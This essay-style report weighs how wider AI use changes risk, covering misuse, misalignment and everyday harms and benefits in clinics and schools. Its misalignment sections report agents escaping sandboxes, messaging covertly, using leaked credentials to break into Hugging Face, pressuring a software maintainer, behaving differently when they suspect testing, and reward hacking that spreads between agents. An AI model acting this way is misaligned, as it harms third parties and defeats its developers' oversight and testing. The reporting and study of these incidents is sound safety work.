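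Software companies can copy a repair to millions of computers in a day at almost no cost. A vaccine takes much longer because scientists have to develop it and test it on people, factories have to make every dose, and someone has to deliver it, all while the disease continues to spread. A person who knows about a software flaw can often either exploit it or repair it, but knowing how to make a dangerous virus is much less useful for stopping one.

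Defenders in biology benefit from checks on supplies such as synthetic DNA, and they are also easier to vet than defenders in software. The people who most need advanced AI for vaccine research work at a fairly small number of universities, companies and public institutes, so a developer could restrict access to vetted users without excluding most defenders. In software, vetting will miss many of the people who need to defend themselves.

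Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and these differences determine how much that matters. Suppose a model is found to raise the chance of a deadly epidemic by one in 10,000 for each year that people can use it without better defences. If it is a closed service and the developer removes the dangerous ability after a month, the added chance is one in 120,000. If the weights are public and good enough defences take 20 years to build, the added chance is about one in 500. If an epidemic would kill a million people, the expected deaths are about 8 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. For a hacking model whose main targets can be repaired within a year, publishing the weights would extend the danger from a month to only a year.

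A delay of a few months is therefore much more useful in software than in biology, because a browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in that time, while a health ministry could make little progress on building vaccine factories. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, a staged release that ended with public weights would only postpone the danger. The developer would have to reliably remove the ability before publishing the weights, or keep them private until much stronger defences were in place.

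## AI that acts against instructions: whether public release adds to the danger

An AI system can do harm that nobody wanted, even when no one is misusing it. It may cheat on a task, go beyond what its user allowed or evade its developer's controls. People who worry about misalignment have two quite different dangers in mind. One is that many agents may each misbehave a little, for instance by reporting unfinished work as finished. The other is that one very capable system, perhaps running as many copies, may escape its developer's control and do enormous damage.

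The number of small failures grows in proportion to how much people use an AI system. If an agent deletes files without permission in one task out of 100,000, and people give it 100 million tasks a month, it will do so about 1,000 times a month. An escape, however, takes only one system and one opportunity, so it could happen before release, while the developer is testing the system on its own computers.

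### Danger before release

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to start work inside the companies that build them, and some never to leave. An internal system may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the company's computers. The company may also use it for AI research. Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming system, one that secretly pursues aims of its own while it helps to build its successor. (They also fear that a company could use such a system to gain unchecked power, which could happen even if the AI obeyed.)

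This was largely a prediction, since companies had published little about their internal use of AI, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Its agents found a way to leave notes for one another on a shared server and got onto the internet through it. Some that were stuck on test problems went looking for the answers. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

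The agents were only trying to pass a test of 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems they discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to join in. One that doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

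So keeping the model unreleased did not protect outsiders from it. The model was also more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a product, because OpenAI had left out protections that its customers' models have. In later tests on the same hacking problems, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

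Public use could still produce as many attacks as laboratory testing, because there is so much more of it. Suppose an unprotected agent attacks another computer in one test out of 1,000, and a protected one does so in one task out of 100,000. A laboratory should then expect 50 attacks from 50,000 tests, and customers should expect 50 from five million tasks. But few customers give an agent an impossible hacking problem, so five million ordinary tasks would probably lead to far fewer.

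OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe case of its kind that the company has identified. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the company rated two of the latest as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. The total doesn't show whether OpenAI's models behave worse than its rivals', since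 a company that searched less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to publish.

A model can also do damage after its developer shares it with others but before its public release. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a replay of the scenario in which the model was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so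 they may attack more often in real work.

### How much protection weakness gives

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR published a review of that judgement in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. However, METR based this mainly on what the models could not yet do, and much less on their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Häggström, who wants developers to prove that a model is safe, would be unlikely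 to accept this as proof.

If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, the risk will grow as they improve, whether or not anyone releases them. But a ministry that gives a year-old chatbot to a million people adds very little to the danger of an escape, because the chatbot isn't capable enough to cause one.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the LessWrong contributor danielms (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. Danielms argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, and that present open-weight models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to start it, while smaller laboratories lack the computing power. Danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open weights. Danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument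 depends on the gap between public and internal models, which danielms thinks is probably widening, and not on trust in the author.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, adds that closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If closed models were aligned and open ones were not, people would have about six months to prepare with the closed models' help. But Alexander also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the aligned closed models this argument depends on may not exist.

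The gap also only delays the danger. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in the July incident. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, as the UK institute estimated, they could reach that level between November 2026 and February 2027. They will probably take longer, because the institute compared them with public closed models, and OpenAI's research model was never public. But once people can download such a model, thousands of people could run it without monitoring, and nobody could switch off every copy. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer models would help more with misalignment than with misuse, because ordinary users have no reason to remove training that stops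 an agent from cheating them.

### Which model people use

The number of small failures depends on how many agents spread and which ones. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

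If those rates held in ordinary work, people could run Astra 78 times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash and still see slightly less cheating. Replacing the worst agent with the best would therefore reduce cheating far more than using the worst half as often. The rates are unlikely to be the same in ordinary work, though, and cheating varies in seriousness. An agent that breaks into other people's computers in 5% of runs is worse than one that skips a check in 50%.

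OpenAI had the lowest rate in December, but its research model had attacked Hugging Face in July. The company may have learned from the attack, or its released models may always have been better behaved than its internal ones. In either case, knowing who made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

### When agents copy one another

Multiplying the number of agents by a cheating rate works only if the rate stays the same as more agents join. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that the rate can change a great deal. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

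Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade the agent to get around the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

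Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of one another's code, with automatic labels showing whether each piece had passed the visible tests and been accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

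Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Among those who saw only honest work, 4% did. Vaid also tested how the number of accepted cheats in the record affected three models:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

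Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are immune.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may simply show agents how to pass. The evidence supports both. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but the rate was still very high. Rejecting cheats also isn't enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

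The habit of cheating carried over to a second problem when the same agent continued in one conversation. The second problem's record was empty, but 70% of agents cheated on it if the first record had shown them an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

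To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

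Team size alone made almost no difference to how often agents cheated. With an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. The risk that Vaid measured therefore comes from agents that build on one another's work, as they might in a large company or a shared code library, and not from a million people who each use an agent separately.

As a rough calculation, suppose each agent has a 7% chance of cheating unprompted. The chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is then about 52% for a team of ten and 99.9% for a team of 100. If the system accepts that cheat and everyone can see it, nearly the whole team may copy it, so a larger team could end up with more agents cheating.

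Honest agents can help if they speak up early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that speed matters. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026), researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference, and one found out how to get credit for worthless proofs. Others copied the trick, and some reported it and suggested a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before any human had read the complaints.

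Vaid's agents did no damage, all their tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also copied methods and goals from one another, and no researcher had planted anything. They show how small failures can combine into a large one, since agents that might only get better marks by cheating alone can break into a company when they share stolen passwords. This can happen inside a laboratory without any public release.

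### Learning from accidents

Public release may also reduce the danger, because real use exposes faults that testers miss, as it did with early airbags. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a developer that runs 100,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while customers who give the model ten million tasks a day should see it about ten times a day. That's a good reason to release a model whose faults do little harm.

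Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a stranger reason to welcome early failures. A rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so you should refuse. She will then break a few bones now instead of dying later. They make the same argument about AI:

1. AI will fail badly at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
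2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds it repugnant to say which premise is false. Their paper is about safety measures, but the same reasoning would support releasing weak models early and widely, so that they fail while they can do only limited damage.

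The obvious premise to reject is that a bad failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because safety has to work almost perfectly and depends on fallible people, whereas doing damage takes no precision. But even if they are right, an early failure helps only if people change course afterwards instead of carrying on as before.

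In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain how this could happen. When an accident occurs, they argue, people who fear AI should use it to win support for a ban on dangerous research. They insist that they do not favour causing accidents. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred still doubt that this strategy is morally acceptable if it makes serious harm more likely for an uncertain gain. They also doubt that it would work, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault and a huge one may come too late. Worst of all, a deceptive system might give no warning, behaving well until it was strong enough to win.

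The events of 2026 support parts of both views. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company's training may have encouraged such behaviour. The people who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp what it meant, so a small warning changed little. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning. It now calls the attack a "warning shot". However, the company learned this from a model it had never released, so the lesson didn't require a public release.

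Accidents are also a poor reason to spread AI widely, because people may be unable to stop using it afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. A hospital that finds a serious fault in an AI agent can switch it off in the first month, but perhaps not after ten years, when the hospital has stopped training people to do the work.

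A better argument for release is that outsiders can study only the models they can access. Vaid could buy access to the models he tested, but no independent researcher could have run his experiments on OpenAI's secret model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) therefore proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a product takes work and companies may earn more by reaching superintelligence first.

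*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that staff fear some of these models are too unsafe to release. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building the next model. This argument is persuasive, particularly since both companies plan to have AI do more and more of the work of building models, with less human oversight, as *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes.

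The public might learn less than Patel hopes. He would let a company use Mythos internally if customers had Fable, the version with safeguards. If safeguards can make a model 100 times less likely to attack other systems, 90 days without an attack by Fable would be weak evidence that Mythos is safe without them. A model that is good at deception could also behave well for 90 days.

Outside inspectors could see the unprotected version without a public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Inspectors would find fewer rare faults than millions of customers would, but they could examine the system that is doing the research. Patel's waiting period would work better if a company also had to give inspectors access.

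### Who pays for the next model

Revenue from even a harmless chatbot could increase the danger by funding a more capable successor. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors will stop paying for it unless they expect a profit. Companies therefore have to keep launching products that people buy. If OpenAI's 100 million subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, some of which would go into new models. Subscribers as a group therefore help to fund systems that could one day escape, even if none of them ever uses one.

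How much this matters depends on what investors expect. A company with poor sales might still raise money for superintelligence because of its research. Sales would matter most when investors began to lose patience.

Free open-weight models could weaken the link by taking customers away. The engineer Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Anthropic's chief executive to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the leading companies down. The policy writer Dean Ball also expects open weights to reduce investment in frontier models, but he sees that as a reason to object to them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies to Ball that if the best models remain much better than free ones, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch, the best models were not worth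 the extra money.

Both could be partly right, because a lead can be valuable and still be too short to recover the cost of the model. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model and earns $2 billion a month from it until a free model catches up. An eight-month lead earns it $16 billion, so it can afford to build another, but a three-month lead earns it only $6 billion, so it loses money. Under Gold's law, the lead would shrink to almost nothing.

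If this slowed the race, wider spread would increase the risk of misuse but reduce the risk of an escape. But Gold's law would not cover models that a company kept to itself. A company with enough money from investors could stop selling its best model and use it only for research, where its agents would have fewer safeguards and outsiders would know least about them.

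## Everyday harms and everyday benefits

Even if no AI system ever escaped and no criminal ever used one, ordinary use would still hurt some people and help others. The totals depend heavily on how many people use AI. If something goes badly wrong for one user in a million each week, a service with a billion users harms 1,000 people a week, or 52,000 a year.

Small benefits add up in the same way. If the service saves each user one minute a week, its billion users together save about 1,900 years every week. So critics of a popular product can nearly always point to thousands of victims, and its defenders can point to an enormous amount of good. Doubling the number of users roughly doubles both totals, so neither total is enough to judge whether wider spread is good. That depends on how the average harm per user compares with the average benefit, and on whether new users resemble current ones.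 The next hundred million may be younger, or less able to tell when a chatbot is wrong.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to commit suicide or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. The states argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation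 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Canadian province of British Columbia and dozens of private plaintiffs have sued too.

OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced a separate version for teenagers. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures don't refute the states' complaint, because a chatbot could help nine in ten teenagers with their homework and still encourage one in 100,000 to harm themselves.

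But the lawsuits don't supply a rate either. They contain allegations that no court has yet tested, and lawyers look for the worst cases. The best-known figures on how often people in crisis use a chatbot come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With today's 1.2 billion users, the same rates would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. Many of these people would have been in trouble anyway, and some may have felt better after the conversation and some worse.

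About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate, about 100,000 of them would do so each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody could see either effect in national statistics. A trial would have to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to reliably detect even a 10% change.

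The net effect on suicide may therefore stay unknown for a long time. A developer can still test whether its chatbot encourages suicide by simulating conversations with suicidal users and reading the replies. If it does, the developer has a duty to fix it whether or not the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes, just as a hospital that saves thousands of patients still has to stop a surgeon from operating drunk.

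### People who never used the system

Chatbot users choose to use the product, but AI can also harm people who don't use it. At the end of December 2025, the social network X made it easy to use xAI's model Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted. Users asked Grok to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't establish how many of the pictures showed real people who had not agreed to them.

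X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and in mid-January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Making these pictures was strictly speaking misuse, since the users meant to do it, but it took no skill. People could already make such pictures with open-weight image models if they knew how to run them. X spread the ability much further by adding it to a service that hundreds of millions of people used, where the results could appear as public replies to the victim. Because Grok was a closed service, X could also restrict it within weeks.

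AI's environmental harm also falls partly on people who don't use it. The harm from a single chat is tiny. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a microwave uses in one second. If 1.2 billion people each made ten such requests a day, they would use about one terawatt-hour a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Not all of that is for AI, but training models, making videos and running agents for hours take far more electricity than answering questions.

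A global average also hides what happens near a particular data centre. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI powered one partly with gas turbines, and residents of the nearby Boxtown neighbourhood complained about the exhaust. They breathe the same air whether or not they have ever used Grok, xAI's chatbot. Farmers without phones likewise bear some of the effects of a warmer climate.

### Trials in clinics

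The evidence for benefits is better, because researchers can give AI to some people at random and compare them with others. Some of the most careful trials are in medicine. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of academic training treat most patients. A program called AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the program, 39,849 in all. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the program. The study came from Penda and OpenAI, and the program used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now long out of date.

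The notes had fewer errors, but patients were not clearly healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a team led by researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more.

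That uncertainty matters at a large scale. Among a million patients, AI might prevent 13,000 failures or cause 1,000. The model cost four cents per patient, so if the middle estimate is right, preventing one failure costs $8 in model fees. A tool this cheap could be worth using even for a small benefit, provided the benefit is real. The trial found no sign that the program had caused serious harm.

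Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the program with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. The child may need surgery. Her story deserves the same treatment as the lawsuits, because it shows that AI can help in this way but not how often it does. Nobody can tell a matching story about a patient who did worse because the program distracted the clinician.

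Another trial suggests why notes can improve more than care does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor then separately examined and treated the same patient, and usually compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI could comment only on what the health worker had written down, so its comments could make a plan tidier and more consistent without accounting for a symptom the health worker had missed.

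A trained person may not filter out an AI's bad advice. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. In 72% of cases, they thought clinicians had made the wrong decision about whether to follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar result from a trial with 50 American doctors. On written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

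All of these models are old, and current ones would probably give better advice. That won't help much if clinicians ignore good advice and follow bad advice, or if the notes leave out what matters. Trials of newer products don't always test whether using AI is better than not using it. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 American adults a specialised chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People felt better prepared with it than with another chatbot, but the study had no group without AI.

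### Trials in schools

Results in education are more encouraging, though they vary with how teachers use AI. In 2024, pupils of about 15 in Benin City, Nigeria, attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school, working in pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4 while a teacher supervised. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report that English scores rose by about 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of a quarter of one moves an average pupil past about 10% of the class.)

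This trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI, because the pupils who used the chatbot also had up to 18 more hours of English lessons than the comparison group. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the draw sat the final test (64% of those who got the sessions and 50% of those who didn't), although the researchers found that their result held after they corrected for the dropouts.

They also say the overall gain, 0.31 standard deviations on a test that included questions about AI and computers, is worth 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a LessWrong post, traces such conversions to an estimate that pupils in poorer countries improve their literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a school year. The conversion makes a moderate gain look spectacular because a year of ordinary schooling in those countries achieves so little.

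*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a later trial in Sierra Leone that avoided the problem of extra hours by giving both groups the same number of lessons. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes, half of which used Gemini in about half of their normal lessons. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. By the trial's estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, so AI raised the average but also widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

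Access to an AI tutor does much less on its own. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other studies found for the same practice website without the AI tutor. Pupils rarely asked the tutor for help. They wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions.

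AI can also leave pupils worse off. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials, describes one with 839 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never used it. For another group, a version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. The survey also covers two experiments with physics pupils in China, which found effects too small to distinguish from zero.

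The largest recent trial supports the idea that design matters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked teachers of applied science and maths courses to design AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in all. Some built coaches that answered questions with further questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI improved by an average of 0.26 standard deviations across classes. So the same technology can strengthen or weaken learning, and the number of students with access doesn't show which is happening. A student who uses a general chatbot alone before a deadline is more like the pupils in Turkey who got worse than like the students in Li's trial.

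### Advice for business owners

In one of the best-known business trials of AI, which ran from May to November 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. Four in five participants had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well may have gained more than 15%, while those who were doing badly did nearly 10% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

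An average gain can hide a loss for people who were already worse off. Suppose a struggling business owner earns $100 a month and a successful one earns $300. If AI lowers the first income by 10% and raises the second by 15%, their combined income rises from $400 to $435, but the poorer owner's income falls to $90.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a small successor trial, measured business plans instead of profits. The 36 students who practised with AI scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for the 16 who didn't. A good plan may lead to a good business, but the Kenyan clinics are a reason not to assume that better documents mean better results.

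### When a benefit to one person can justify harm to another

Even if we knew exactly how much harm and benefit to expect, a moral problem would remain, because the two often fall on different people. Suppose first that everyone who runs a risk also gets the benefit. A one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each week adds up to about one in 19,000 a year, roughly half an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Many adults would accept that risk for a tool they use every day, and it would be strange to forbid them.

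But that argument works only if the risk is about the same for everyone. If nearly all of the harm falls on the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, an average weekly risk of one in a million becomes about one in 700 for them, a risk they might refuse if they knew about it. A person whose chatbot is feeding a delusion will also have trouble noticing the danger, so his continued use is weak evidence of consent.

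The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a reason not to add up users' benefits when the victims aren't users themselves. He imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, saving users a billion minutes in total cannot make up for one teenager's death.

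Applied strictly, this principle would forbid almost everything people do on a large scale. Broadcasters build television towers knowing that some workers will probably die, yet few people think television is wrong. This may be because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, and because the builders take reasonable precautions. Whether developers take reasonable precautions is a good test for AI too. If a developer could easily prevent a harm, the product's other benefits are a poor excuse for it. Grok could answer questions just as well without digitally undressing anyone, so its usefulness did nothing to justify that feature.

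Compensation can narrow the gap between those who gain and those who lose. If 1,000 people a week suffered harm worth $1 million each, a service with a billion users would have to charge each user an extra dollar a week to compensate them. If the users wouldn't pay that much, the product probably isn't worth its harm. Courts can push companies to compensate victims. Levy notes that in August 2026 the social media company Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety. But money can't compensate the dead, and victims have to prove who harmed them. That might be possible for someone whose picture a stranger altered, but not for a farmer whose crop failed in a hotter summer. People who lose their jobs to AI have a similar complaint, although that harm has more to do with economic power.

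These cases also bear on Hansson's condition that people exposed to a risk should get a fair share of the advantages. The residents of Boxtown could get cheaper electricity or cleaner generators, but it is hard to see what a woman gains from a system that makes it easy to undress her in public.

### Poor clinics, rich countries and children

Whether AI does more good than harm also depends on what it replaces. In the invented rural clinic, nurses gave harmful advice to 6 patients in 100, and an AI adviser lowered this to 5. If patients in a rich city used the same adviser instead of seeing a doctor who harms 3 in 100, it would harm two more people in every 100. It would therefore be right to offer the adviser in the clinic but wrong to let it replace the doctor in the city, even though it would be equally unsafe in both places.

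Human tutors are another alternative that many poor schools lack. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils, in which those with an AI tutor solved 66.2% of problems on a new topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The human tutors also supervised the AI's messages, so the trial didn't test whether the AI could replace them. But a school without tutors would benefit even from an AI tutor that worked much less well than this one.

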